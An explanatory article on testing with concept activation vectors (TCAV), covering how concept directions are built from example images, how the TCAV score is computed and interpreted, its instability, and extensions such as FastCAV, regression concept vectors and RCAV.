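# Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) and its extensions

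## What does testing with concept activation vectors try to find out?

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) is a method for checking whether a trained neural network's output depends on a concept that a person chooses, such as stripes, the colour red or a sign of disease in a medical scan. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018) and tried it on image classifiers.

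The standard example is a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, one of which is "zebra". Its training data paired each photograph with the name of an object, and no photograph was labelled "striped". TCAV tests whether the network's zebra score still depends on stripes. The score might instead depend on dry grass in the background, the outline of a horse, or some mixture that has no name. High accuracy doesn't show which of these the network relies on, because the stripes, the grass and the horse shape appear together in most zebra photographs.

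### Layers, gradients and directions

An image classifier takes in a picture as a long list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many simple units, and each unit combines numbers from the layer before into one new number. The numbers that a layer computes for one input are its activations. A layer with m units produces m of them, and the whole method rests on treating that list as a point in a space with m axes, one per unit. Every photograph lands somewhere in this space. (Many image networks arrange a layer's output as a grid with several channels at each position. Kim and colleagues flatten the grid into one list, so that m is width times height times channels.)

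The network produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. TCAV uses the logit, which is easier to interpret here because the probability of "zebra" also drops when the score for "horse" goes up.

Choosing a layer l splits the network into two parts. The first turns a picture x into activations f<sub>l</sub>(x), and the second, h<sub>l,k</sub>, turns those activations into the logit for class k. TCAV measures how the zebra logit would change if these activations, rather than the pixels, were slightly different.

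The gradient answers this for each activation separately. It is the list of rates at which the logit changes as each activation changes while the others stay put. Suppose a toy layer has two units and the gradient for some photograph is (3, −1). Raising the first activation by 0.01 then raises the logit by about 0.03, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.01. To find out what happens when both move at once along a direction v of length one, multiply the matching entries and add them up. For v = (0.6, 0.8) that gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, so the logit rises by about 0.01 for a step of 0.01. This sum is the dot product of gradient and direction, and the rate that it yields is the directional derivative:

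$$\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

The directional derivative holds for small steps near one input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes TCAV as replacing the second part of the network with a new linear approximation around each input's activations. The gradient may differ for another zebra photograph, and the directional derivative may even change sign.

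TCAV gets a direction for "striped" from a linear classifier, which is about the simplest way to tell two groups of points apart. The classifier has a list of weights w, one per axis, and an offset b. It assigns a point a to one group if w · a + b is positive and to the other if it is negative. The boundary between the groups is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. The weight list w is also a direction, at right angles to the boundary (mathematicians call it the normal vector) and pointing towards the positive side. If the positive points are activations from pictures of striped things and the negative ones come from random pictures, then w points towards "more striped", or at least towards whatever separated those particular pictures at that layer. This direction is the concept activation vector, or CAV.

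### Why not a heatmap?

When Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, a popular way to explain an image classifier was the saliency map, a heatmap laid over a single picture. Saliency maps also use a gradient, but with respect to the pixels, so each pixel's brightness shows how fast the logit changes with that pixel's value. A map for a zebra photograph might highlight the animal's flank, but the flank has stripes, a shape, a texture of short hair and a strong contrast with the background, and the map doesn't show which of these affected the logit. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of explanations based on input features in general: knowing where in the picture the evidence is may not explain what the network has detected there.

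Kim and colleagues had two further objections to heatmaps. The first is that each heatmap covers only one picture, so anyone who wants to know what matters for "zebra" in general has to look through many maps and form an impression. In their example, the maps of two cat photographs differ in how bright the ears are, and neither map shows how much ears matter for "cat" in general. The second objection is that heatmaps give users no way to ask their own questions. According to Mucsányi and colleagues, people want to know things like whether the person or the cash machine mattered for a prediction, which of them mattered more, and whether this holds for other pictures of the same class.

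Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that heatmaps are unreliable, including work in which maps from a network with random weights resembled those from the trained one. In their own experiment, people who used heatmaps to judge whether a picture or its caption mattered more to the network did barely better than chance. The random-weights result doesn't apply equally to all heatmap methods. In the tests that Mucsányi and colleagues review, Guided Backpropagation still showed the object's outline after the experimenters scrambled the network's weights, while plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed considerably. So the stronger argument for TCAV is probably that it can be used to answer a different question, one about a named concept and a whole class.

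The 2018 paper sets out four aims for the method. Users should need little or no expertise in machine learning. They should be able to ask about any concept, including one that nobody considered when training the network. The method should work without retraining or modifying the network. It should also give a single number for an entire class, whereas a heatmap explains one input.

The alternative to the third aim is to build a network so that one of its layers has to predict named concepts and the final decision depends on those predictions. Poeta and colleagues call such models explainable by design. Engineers have to choose this design before training, so adopting it is expensive for an owner who already has a working model. TCAV is applied after training, using examples of the concept that the user supplies. For some of their tests, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept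 from an image search engine. Mucsányi and colleagues still count supplying examples as a drawback, because the work grows with the number of concepts. They add that the concept has to separate well from other things in the activation space, which may not happen in shallow networks.

Nothing in the procedure is special to photographs, either. The code that Kim and colleagues released includes an example with discrete, non-image data.

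### The procedure

For the zebra question the whole thing takes five steps.

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, for instance striped objects of many kinds (the concept set), and a second collection to contrast them with, usually random pictures (the negative set).
2. Run both collections through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart, and take the direction at right angles to its boundary, on the striped side. This is the CAV.
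4. Take photographs of zebras and, for each one, work out whether a small step from its activations along the CAV would raise or lower the zebra logit.
5. Count the share of zebra photographs for which the logit would rise. That share is the TCAV score. Then repeat the procedure with other random pictures, to see whether the result survives.

The network's weights stay fixed. The striped pictures don't have to contain zebras, and the zebra photographs don't have to be labeled for stripes. The small step changes only the list of activations, so no stripes are added to any image.

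### Present in the activations, or used for the output?

Steps 1 to 3 on their own are an older technique called probing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to see whether it can recover some property of the input. If a probe for stripes succeeds on pictures outside its training set, the activations contain information about stripes. A fair amount of research shows that the network doesn't necessarily rely on that information.

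In vision, a classifier can recover features even from an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of a large letter made of many small copies of another letter, so that the "shape" and the "texture" of each image could vary independently. They fed these to AlexNet, an image network, with its initial random weights. A linear classifier on the last convolutional layer (the last layer that keeps the grid arrangement) identified either letter more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing. The information had carried over from the input. When they trained networks to report one feature, the others became harder to recover but remained recoverable above chance, even though they were irrelevant to the task.

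Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found the same with text. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only training pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one such network still recovered tense with about 83 per cent accuracy, against 50 for guessing, and a probe on a network trained with mixed tenses did no better. Much of this accuracy came from word representations that the networks had inherited from earlier training. With random representations instead, accuracy fell to roughly 63 per cent, but the two networks still scored about the same.

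So a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the property it detects. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) states that a property must be extractable for the model to use it, but that extractability isn't enough. This is still the accepted view. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a layer can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

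To find out whether a model uses the information in its activations, one has to look at its output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the information from the activations and observes how the model's behaviour changes. In step 4, TCAV goes beyond a probe by computing how the logit would respond to a small step along the CAV, without removing anything. If the output of the layers after the cut doesn't change along that direction, the directional derivative is zero, however accurate the classifier in step 3 is.

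The derivative measures whether the logit responds to a direction, but whether that direction represents stripes depends on the pictures used to find it. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. The researchers trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain artefact, the view through a microscope lens, and then examined it with a collection in which they had added the artefact to pictures of melanoma. Importance scores from CAVs were high, even though the network could not have learned to rely on an artefact that was absent from its training. With another artefact, a timestamp that was also absent from all the training data, the score from the standard kind of CAV ranged from 0.5 to 11 per cent of the total importance across all concepts, depending on which of several similar collections the researchers used.

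Rane and colleagues attribute this to correlation. If the lens appears mostly in melanoma pictures, a classifier can separate "lens" from "no lens" partly by signs of melanoma, so it's not surprising that the melanoma logit responds. They also group CAVs with probes, as methods that only test whether a concept is decodable. That seems too harsh on TCAV, given step 4, and their paper proposes a competing method. But the experiment is a good reason to interpret a high TCAV score as meaning that the output responds to this direction, and to require separate support for the claim that the output depends on the concept.

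### What the user has to decide

Two people can test the same network on the zebra question and get different scores without either making a mistake, because the procedure leaves five choices to the user.

The examples define the concept, so if every striped picture in the set is a shirt, the CAV may point towards clothing as much as towards stripes. The negative examples matter just as much, because the classifier learns to separate the two sets. If the negatives are random pictures, it learns to tell stripes from anything else, whereas if they are pictures of dots and meshes, it learns to tell stripes from other patterns. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing heatmaps of concepts, takes its negatives from the other concepts under study.

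The user also has to choose a layer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that users generally pick a deeper one, but that the right choice depends heavily on the concept and the network's design, and that shallower layers may represent some concepts better. The choice matters because, as *E-TCAV* (2026) reports, different layers often give different results.

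The user can also choose the classifier, or do without one. *ConEx* subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the concept examples and uses the difference as the direction, arguing that it is less affected by small disturbances.

The last choice is the statistic. The standard score records only whether the logit would rise, so a barely positive response counts as much as a strong one. Kim and colleagues mention that the score could take the size of the response into account instead. The user must also decide how many CAVs to compute, because each new draw of random pictures gives a slightly different direction. For this reason, *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the CAV as a random quantity. According to its analysis, a score from a single CAV can vary widely between draws, while averaging over several CAVs takes more computation and tends towards underconfidence.

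## How is a concept direction made from sets of examples?

A CAV is made from a set of concept pictures and a set of random ones, and advice differs on how many to use. Kim and colleagues used 30 per concept in some tests, while the University of Würzburg's *lecture 9* gives 20 concept images and 20 random ones as typical. The *TCAV Image* tutorial for Captum, a software library for interpreting neural networks, uses 120 pictures each for the concepts striped, zigzagged and dotted. These come from Broden, a collection of pictures with concept labels, and the random ones come from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) recommend at least 60 per concept, because the CAVs' accuracy stayed high in three networks when they used more than that.

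The activations from these pictures form a very wide table. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the last convolutional layer produces a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 channels at each position, which flattens into a list of 100,352 numbers. With 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones, the table has 120 rows and 100,352 columns. Newer networks are even larger, and one that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested has 1,049,600 activations at the corresponding point. Flattening also gives each position in the picture its own entries in the list, so stripes in the top left corner raise different entries from stripes in the bottom right.

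### Fitting the classifier

The original TCAV code fits a linear support vector machine (SVM) by default, according to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026). The code also offers logistic regression. Captum bases its default on the same routine from the Python library scikit-learn, and users can substitute their own classifier.

Both classifiers look for the weights w and offset b of a flat boundary, but they penalise mistakes differently. Label the concept pictures y = 1 and the negatives y = −1. The SVM then minimises

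$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot a_i+b)\bigr)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is zero for any picture far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Logistic regression instead uses a smoother penalty that shrinks as a picture moves further to the correct side but never reaches zero. The second term, the regularization, penalizes long weight vectors. Captum sets the regularization strength α to 0.01.

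Regularization matters a great deal because there are far more activations than pictures. In a space with 100,352 axes, a flat boundary can separate 120 points under practically any labelling. Infinitely many boundaries do so without error, and their normals can point in very different directions. Unpenalised logistic regression then has no best solution, since making w longer always lowers the loss a little more. With the penalty there is exactly one solution, as Wenkmann and Garreau note, and scikit-learn's logistic regression applies a mild penalty by default.

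The penalty also forces the CAV to be a weighted combination of the examples' own activations. Giving weight to a direction along which the 120 pictures don't differ would lengthen w without helping to separate them, so the weight there is zero. The penalty picks one boundary out of many, but nothing in the penalty favors the one that corresponds to stripes.

Finally, the user divides w by its length, so that sensitivities to different concepts refer to steps of the same size, and makes sure that w points towards the concept. The direction is easy to get wrong because a classifier for two groups has only one weight vector, which points towards whichever group has the second label. Captum and *tcav pytorch*, a PyTorch version of the original code, both reverse the vector's sign to get the CAV for the first group. Without this reversal, a user whose concept is the first group would report that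 stripes lower the zebra logit when they actually raise it.

### Subtracting averages instead

A much simpler way to get a direction is to subtract one folder's average activations from the other's, as *ConEx* does:

$$v=\bar a_C-\bar a_N$$

Here ā<sub>C</sub> is the mean activation of the concept set and ā<sub>N</sub> that of the negative set. This is the difference-of-means CAV, which Wenkmann and Garreau credit to a 2019 dissertation by Tyler Martin. FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the mean of all the pictures together:

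$$v_{\text{fast}}=\bar a_C-\bar a_{C\cup N}=\frac{n_N}{n_C+n_N}\,(\bar a_C-\bar a_N)$$

where n<sub>C</sub> and n<sub>N</sub> are the sizes of the two sets. The fraction in front is just a positive number, so the two formulas always give the same direction, and after scaling to length one they give the same CAV. Take a toy layer with two units, in which the concept pictures average (5, 2) and an equal number of negatives average (2, 1). The difference of means is (3, 1). The mean of everything is (3.5, 1.5), so FastCAV gives (1.5, 0.5), which is half as long and points the same way.

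Subtracting the random images' average activation from the concept images' average works about as well as training a classifier. An SVM's direction is also a difference between two averages, but they are weighted, and images far enough on the correct side of the boundary get a weight of zero. Schmalwasser and colleagues counted the remaining images, called support vectors, for 40 concepts in ResNet-50, using 50 concept and 50 random images at a time. They found that 77 per cent of the concept images and 98 per cent of the random ones were support vectors. With so few images left out, the SVM's weighted averages can't be very far from the plain ones.

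FastCAV's advantage is speed, because it needs one pass through the table of activations, while the SVM's training makes many. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that FastCAV was on average 46.4 times, and up to 63.6 times, faster than an SVM trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example. They ran both on ordinary processors with 60 concept and 60 random images. The average is consistent with their timings for the last layer before the output. In their averages over several layers, the ratio ranges from about 36 to about 120, depending on the network.

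The speedup also depends on which method FastCAV is compared with. In a smaller comparison, FastCAV was between 20 and 56 times faster than ridge classification, a penalised least-squares method, and several hundred times faster than logistic regression. (The 46-fold gain was over the SVM, not over logistic regression as Wenkmann and Garreau cite it.) FastCAV doesn't shorten the time needed to run the pictures through the network. The gain hardly matters for a handful of concepts and one layer, but it does when many CAVs are needed. Schmalwasser and colleagues, for example, recomputed CAVs for dozens of textures, each against 100 random sets, after every round of a network's training.

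On average the quality was similar. FastCAV separated unseen pictures more accurately in 44 per cent of cases and the SVM in 37 per cent, with ties in the rest. The cosine similarity between their directions averaged between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network. (This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.)

The SVM and the difference of means give exactly the same direction only if both sets of activations follow Gaussian distributions that spread equally in every direction, and practically every picture is a support vector. Real activations don't behave like this. Suppose one unit responds weakly but reliably to stripes, while another varies widely for unrelated reasons. The two folders' averages may then differ more on the second unit by chance, and the difference of means will point mostly along it. A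 classifier can learn to discount the noisy unit. Something like this probably happened in one layer of a vision transformer, where the SVM reached 95 per cent accuracy and FastCAV 55, barely above guessing. Accuracy differed by more than 25 points in 2.8 per cent of the CAVs, although FastCAV was more accurate in more than half of them. Discounting noise can also tilt a classifier's normal away from the concept.

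### Contrasting one concept with another

Kim and colleagues noticed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to give CAVs that point in similar directions, which makes it hard to tell which concept a network responds to. To address this, they use relative CAVs, which take examples of the competing concepts as negatives. With dotted, striped and meshed textures, for instance, the classifier for stripes uses the dotted and meshed pictures as its negative set.

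Stripes, dots and meshes are all repetitive, high in contrast and often printed on fabric. A CAV trained to separate striped pictures from random photographs can reflect these shared properties, because they help to tell the two sets apart. They don't help to separate stripes from dots and meshes, so a CAV trained on that comparison is closer to representing long parallel lines.

The difference-of-means formula makes the consequences easy to work out. If v<sub>stripe</sub> and v<sub>dot</sub> are both measured against the same random pictures, the random mean cancels:

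$$\bar a_{\text{stripe}}-\bar a_{\text{dot}}=(\bar a_{\text{stripe}}-\bar a_N)-(\bar a_{\text{dot}}-\bar a_N)=v_{\text{stripe}}-v_{\text{dot}}$$

Before the direction is scaled to length one, the sensitivity to "stripes rather than dots" equals the sensitivity to stripes minus the sensitivity to dots. If the logit for a zebra photograph doesn't respond to stripes and falls at a rate of 2 along the dots direction, the relative sensitivity is 0 − (−2) = 2, which makes stripes appear to matter. If the logit instead rises at a rate of 1 along the stripes direction and 3 along the dots direction, the relative sensitivity is 1 − 3 = −2, even though stripes raise the logit.

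With three textures and equally large sets, the three relative directions add up to zero before scaling. A photograph therefore can't have positive sensitivity to all three, however much its logit depends on texture in general. This makes a relative CAV useful for ranking competing concepts but a poor way to decide whether any of them matters, which requires random negatives. Reports of a relative score should name both the concept and the concepts it was compared with.

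Schmalwasser and colleagues built CAVs for findings in chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs, using labels from radiologists' written reports. They expected X-rays whose reports ruled a finding out to make better negatives than random ones, but accuracy fell with all three methods they tried. They suspect a sampling problem. Another possibility is that radiologists tend to rule a finding out explicitly when they had some reason to look for it, which would make those images harder to tell from the positive ones. The lower accuracy would then reflect a harder comparison, not necessarily a worse CAV.

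### Concepts that come in degrees

Stripes are either there or not, more or less, but the size of a cell nucleus is a measurement. To build an ordinary CAV for "large nuclei", someone would have to choose a cut-off and throw away the differences on either side of it. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the classifier with a regression. They had a network that sorts small patches of tissue images into tumour and non-tumour, and a separate set of 300 breast-tissue patches in which annotators had traced the nuclei. From the outlines they computed numbers for each patch, such as the average area of its nuclei and the contrast of the texture inside them. Then they looked for the vector v whose dot product with the patch's activations comes closest to its measured value c, in the sense of the smallest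 total squared error:

$$c_j\approx v\cdot f_l(x_j)$$

This regression concept vector points in the direction in which the predicted measurement rises fastest. The rest of TCAV works as before, so a positive directional derivative means the tumour output rises as the activations move towards larger nuclei. The method assumes that equal increases in size correspond to equal steps along one straight line, which may not be true.

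R² is the counterpart to a classifier's accuracy and measures the share of the variation in the measurements that the regression accounts for. The regression fitted texture contrast and nucleus area well from the early layers on. For the Euler coefficient, a measure of how many holes a shape has, R² averaged close to zero and varied widely between runs, and Graziani and colleagues concluded that the concept's vector might be a random direction. They therefore multiply their own importance score by R², which pushes the scores of poorly fitted concepts towards zero. R² needs the same caution as accuracy, because least squares can usually fit the measurements perfectly when there are more activations than patches. In that case, only the R² on patches left out of the fit is informative.

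### Checking a new CAV

Kim and colleagues point out that any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both sets are random, so a new CAV needs some checking before anyone interprets it.

The easiest check is to hold back some pictures and see whether the classifier sorts them correctly. Captum sets aside a third by default and returns the accuracy on them. Accuracy on the training pictures is not a useful check because, with so many axes, nearly any split is separable. Held-out accuracy is imprecise when the sets are small. With 30 concept and 30 random pictures, a third is 20 pictures, so each mistake lowers accuracy by five percentage points. Unequal sets can also inflate accuracy, as *α-TCAV* warns. With 30 striped pictures and 970 random ones, a classifier that labels every picture random is 97 per cent accurate. The code in *tcav pytorch* trims both sets to the same size and reports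 accuracy for each separately.

Kim and colleagues compared the linear classifiers' held-out accuracy across layers. Accuracy was high throughout the network for simple concepts such as colours, and increased in the later layers for objects and people. They treat this accuracy as a lower bound because a layer may represent a concept in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

However, high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a CAV is stable or that it represents the intended concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained SVMs for each concept against 30 different random sets at ResNet-50's last convolutional layer. The classifiers were 98 per cent accurate on average, but the average cosine similarity between CAVs for the same concept was 0.19, a nearly perpendicular angle of about 79 degrees. For FastCAV, the similarity was 0.82 at the same accuracy, partly because the concept images, which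 determine half of its formula, stayed the same. Accuracy can also be misleading when the examples share another feature. If all the striped pictures show shirts, the held-out ones will too, so a classifier that detects cloth instead of stripes will still score well.

Sorting pictures by their similarity to a CAV can help expose unintended content in the concept set. The user takes pictures that were not used to make the CAV, computes the cosine similarity between each one's activations and the CAV, and looks at the most and least similar pictures. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV made from pictures of chief executives. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the executives' suits. When they sorted pictures of neckties using a CAV made from pictures of female models, women wearing neckties ranked highest.

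Whether sorting pictures by their similarity to a CAV exposes a flaw in it depends on the collection. If a CAV meant to represent stripes represents cloth instead, the results will still look fine in a collection of striped shirts. The error would show only if the collection included striped things that aren't cloth, or cloth without stripes. Someone also has to interpret the sorted list, and it is easy to stop once the top few pictures look right.

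The last check is to generate a picture that moves the activations as far as possible along the CAV. An optimiser starts from random pixels and changes them step by step. Kim and colleagues did this for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies, and got patterns that resemble each of them. The method needs no test pictures, so it can reveal a feature that nobody thought to include. But the optimiser pushes the activations to an extreme that ordinary photographs may never reach, so the picture may not show how the direction behaves for a typical zebra. Random directions also yield patterns, and people readily see things in patterns. It would be sensible to make a few pictures from CAVs of random images as well, and to ask someone who doesn't know which is which to pick out the ones made from the stripes CAV.

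## What does the TCAV score measure?

Once a CAV has passed such checks, the user can work out how the class logit responds to it. Take one photograph x, move its activations a distance ε along the CAV v, and divide the resulting change in the logit by ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, this ratio settles on a value that Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity of class k to concept C at layer l:

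$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\left.\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,h_{l,k}\bigl(f_l(x)+\epsilon v\bigr)\right|_{\epsilon=0}=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v$$

The middle expression is the value that the ratio settles on, written as a derivative at ε = 0, and the right-hand side is the same directional derivative as before. The two are equal because the error in estimating a step's effect from the gradient shrinks faster than the step. In practice, software computes the gradient once per photograph instead of taking the step, and reuses that gradient for every concept at that layer.

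The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs whose sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{n^{+}}{n}$$

Here n is the number of inputs labelled k, including any the network misclassifies, and n<sup>+</sup> is the number of these inputs with a sensitivity above zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two units, the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), and the user has five zebra photographs. The gradient for the first photograph is (1, 1), so the sensitivity is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The table gives the sensitivities of all five photographs for this CAV and for another of about (0.64, 0.77).

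| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity along (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity along (0.64, 0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.4) | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 5 | (−2, 0) | −1.20 | −1.28 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.6** | **0.8** |
| **Mean sensitivity** | | **0.156** | **0.156** |

With the original CAV, three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.6. The other CAV points about three degrees away, a difference that a new draw of random pictures could easily cause. This turns the fourth sensitivity from slightly negative to slightly positive, which raises the score to 0.8 but hardly changes the mean sensitivity.

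### What counting signs gains and loses

A sensitivity is positive if the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees and negative if it is more, regardless of the gradient's length. One photograph with an unusually steep gradient can therefore dominate the mean sensitivity, but not the score. For example, if the first photograph's gradient were (10, 10), the mean would rise to 2.68. If instead the fifth photograph's were (−20, 0), the mean would fall to −2.00. The score would be 0.6 in both cases.

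The same property makes the score independent of the scale of a layer's activations. Multiplying all the activations by ten and dividing the weights applied to them by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Each sensitivity along the same CAV falls to a tenth of its previous value, but the score stays the same. The score also always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a mean sensitivity of 0.156 is hard to judge without knowing how far apart typical activations are.

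The score does not reflect how strongly the logit responds. The first photograph's 1.40 counts as much as the third's 0.20, and the fourth's −0.02 counts as much against the concept as the fifth's −1.20. For the fourth photograph, the angle between the gradient and the CAV is about 92 degrees, so tilting the CAV by three degrees is enough to change the sign.

All the photographs in a class share one CAV, so a tilt can change many signs at once. A single change would hardly affect the score of a class with hundreds of photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues found an average angle of about 79 degrees between SVM directions for the same concept, so real CAVs may tilt much further than three degrees. Much of that tilt could be harmless, though, because it could be in directions that don't affect the logit.

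Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the CAVs and the sensitivities fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random pictures used. The variance of the TCAV score, however, fell at first and then levelled off in many of their settings. They attribute the levelling off mainly to inputs whose sensitivity is at or near zero, and warn that a user might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

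The benefit of adding random pictures depends on how close the true sensitivity is to zero. Suppose the fourth photograph's true sensitivity is −0.02 and the random pictures add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The user gets a positive sign in about 42 per cent of runs. With a hundred times as many random pictures, the standard deviation drops to 0.01 and the sign is wrong in only about 2 per cent of runs. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative however many pictures the user adds. More pictures therefore help with a weak response, but the number needed may be impractical. *α-TCAV* addresses this by replacing the sign with a smooth curve, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about half a vote.

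### Reading a score

A score of 0.8 for stripes and zebras means that, for 80 per cent of the zebra photographs, a small enough step along the stripes CAV at the tested layer would raise the zebra logit. It doesn't mean that stripes account for 80 per cent of the decision, that 80 per cent of the zebras have visible stripes, or that the network is 80 per cent likely to use stripes. It also doesn't mean that stripes are twice as important as a concept with a score of 0.4, since a score of 0.4 means that the logit doesn't rise for most of the photographs.

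Ranking concepts by TCAV score can mislead because the score counts how many photographs have a positive sensitivity and ignores its size. For example, the zebra logit might have a sensitivity to grass of 0.001 for every zebra photograph, and a sensitivity to stripes of 2 for 90% of them and −0.1 for the rest. Grass would score 1 and stripes 0.9, so grass would rank higher even though the logit barely responds to it.

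Wenkmann and Garreau describe a score of 0.5 as the absence of a consistent effect, which is more careful than the common reading that the concept is irrelevant. For example, half the photographs in a class "bus" might show red double-deckers, with a sensitivity to red of 3, and the other half yellow school buses, with a sensitivity of −3. The score would be 0.5 even though the network responds strongly to red in every photograph. The mean sensitivity would be zero, so it wouldn't reveal the effect either. A histogram would show two separate groups, and the user has already computed the sensitivities needed to plot it.

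A score near 0 usually means that moving towards the concept lowers the logit for almost every input. People who expect a scale from "unimportant" to "important" tend to misread such scores. However, *α-TCAV* points out that a concept to which the logit doesn't respond at all also scores 0, because the definition counts only sensitivities above zero. Sensitivities of exactly zero can occur in practice because many networks contain units that stay switched off over a range of inputs and pass on no gradient. The sensitivities distinguish the two cases, since they are mostly negative in the first and zero in the second.

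The TCAV score also concerns a single logit rather than the final classification. If a step towards stripes raises the zebra logit by 0.01 and the horse logit by 0.03, the photograph counts as positive for zebra, even though the step makes horse more likely relative to zebra. A concept that raises every logit equally would get a score of 1 for every class without changing any probabilities. Comparing the sensitivities of the competing logits would reveal such cases.

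### Small steps and large changes

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change in a photograph's activations. Users are generally more interested in a large change, such as removing a zebra's stripes. If the logit changes linearly along the CAV, the derivative predicts the effect of both. Its prediction for the large change can be badly wrong if the logit saturates, meaning that it rises at first and then levels off.

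Let t be the amount of stripes in a photograph, measured along the CAV, and suppose the zebra logit contains the term 6(1 − e<sup>−t</sup>). For a typical zebra with t = 4, the slope is only 0.11. At that slope, removing all four units of stripes would lower the logit by 0.44, but the actual drop is 5.89, more than thirteen times as much. This affects the TCAV score less than it affects the mean slope, because the slope is still positive and the photograph therefore counts in favour of stripes.

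The score also fails with a slightly different curve. If the logit rises by 3 per unit up to t = 2 and is flat beyond that, the slope at t = 4 is zero. No zebra then counts as positive, and stripes score 0, even though removing them would lower the logit by 6. If the logit instead peaks and then declines, because no zebra in the training data was that stripy, the slope is negative and the score is again 0. This is a particular concern for TCAV because it uses photographs of the class itself. Nearly all zebras already have stripes, so the procedure tests the effect of making a striped animal slightly stripier.

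One remedy is to take a real step. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, proposed a method called RCAV, which moves the activations a fixed distance α along the CAV, runs the remaining layers, and records the change in the predicted probability p<sub>k</sub>:

$$s_{C,k}(x)=p_k\bigl(f_l(x)+\alpha v\bigr)-p_k\bigl(f_l(x)\bigr)$$

*Robust Semantic Interpretability: Revisiting Concept Activation Vectors* compares its own method, RCAV, with TCAV on images of lymph-node tissue. The cancerous tissue in the training images was given higher contrast, so the network could use contrast as a shortcut. The paper then changed the contrast of each test image by 3 per cent and measured how much the prediction changed, which gave a true sensitivity for every image. Given two images, RCAV correctly picked the more sensitive one 92 per cent of the time, while the sensitivities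 from TCAV did so 45 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

Pfau and colleagues attribute the gap to TCAV's reliance on a straight-line approximation, but their own figures make that doubtful. RCAV ordered 81 per cent of pairs correctly even with a step a hundred times shorter than the standard one. Between those two step sizes, the average change in probability grew in proportion to the step, from 0.00002 to 0.002, as a straight-line approximation would predict. The 45 per cent also comes from the earliest of four layers. At the other three, TCAV reached 68 to 70 per cent and RCAV reached 83 to 91 per cent.

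The methods also differ in what they measure, which may matter more. RCAV measures probabilities, as did the check against real contrast changes. The paper describes TCAV's sensitivity as a cosine similarity, which would discard the length of the gradient and therefore much of the information about which images the model responds to strongly. The experiment is good evidence for keeping the size of the response when comparing individual images, but weaker evidence that a longer step is necessary.

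A longer step requires choosing its length, and it can push the activations to values that no real photograph produces. *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) instead averages gradients along a path from a reference input, also because plain gradients are too local.

### Other ways to summarise the sensitivities

Some alternatives to the standard score also discard the size of the response. For a whole class, RCAV counts signs and subtracts 0.5, so that zero is neutral. It counts an exact zero as positive, so a concept with no effect would get the highest possible value. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports the distance between the score and 0.5, which treats support and opposition alike, since 0.1 and 0.9 both become 0.4. Neither change makes the score more stable. In the worked example, the three-degree tilt triples the distance from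 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.3.

The simplest way to keep the size of the directional derivative is to use the derivative itself. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) did this for each input and compared the result with a measured effect. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect changed, for example from good food to bad food, while the rest stayed the same. The difference between a language model's outputs for the two versions is the true effect of that change on the model.

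These effects differed greatly in size. In a model that predicts star ratings, changing the food from bad to good raised the rating by 1.90 stars on average, while the same change for noise raised it by 0.75. If both changes raise the rating for nearly all reviews, a count of signs gives both concepts a score close to 1 and doesn't show the difference in size.

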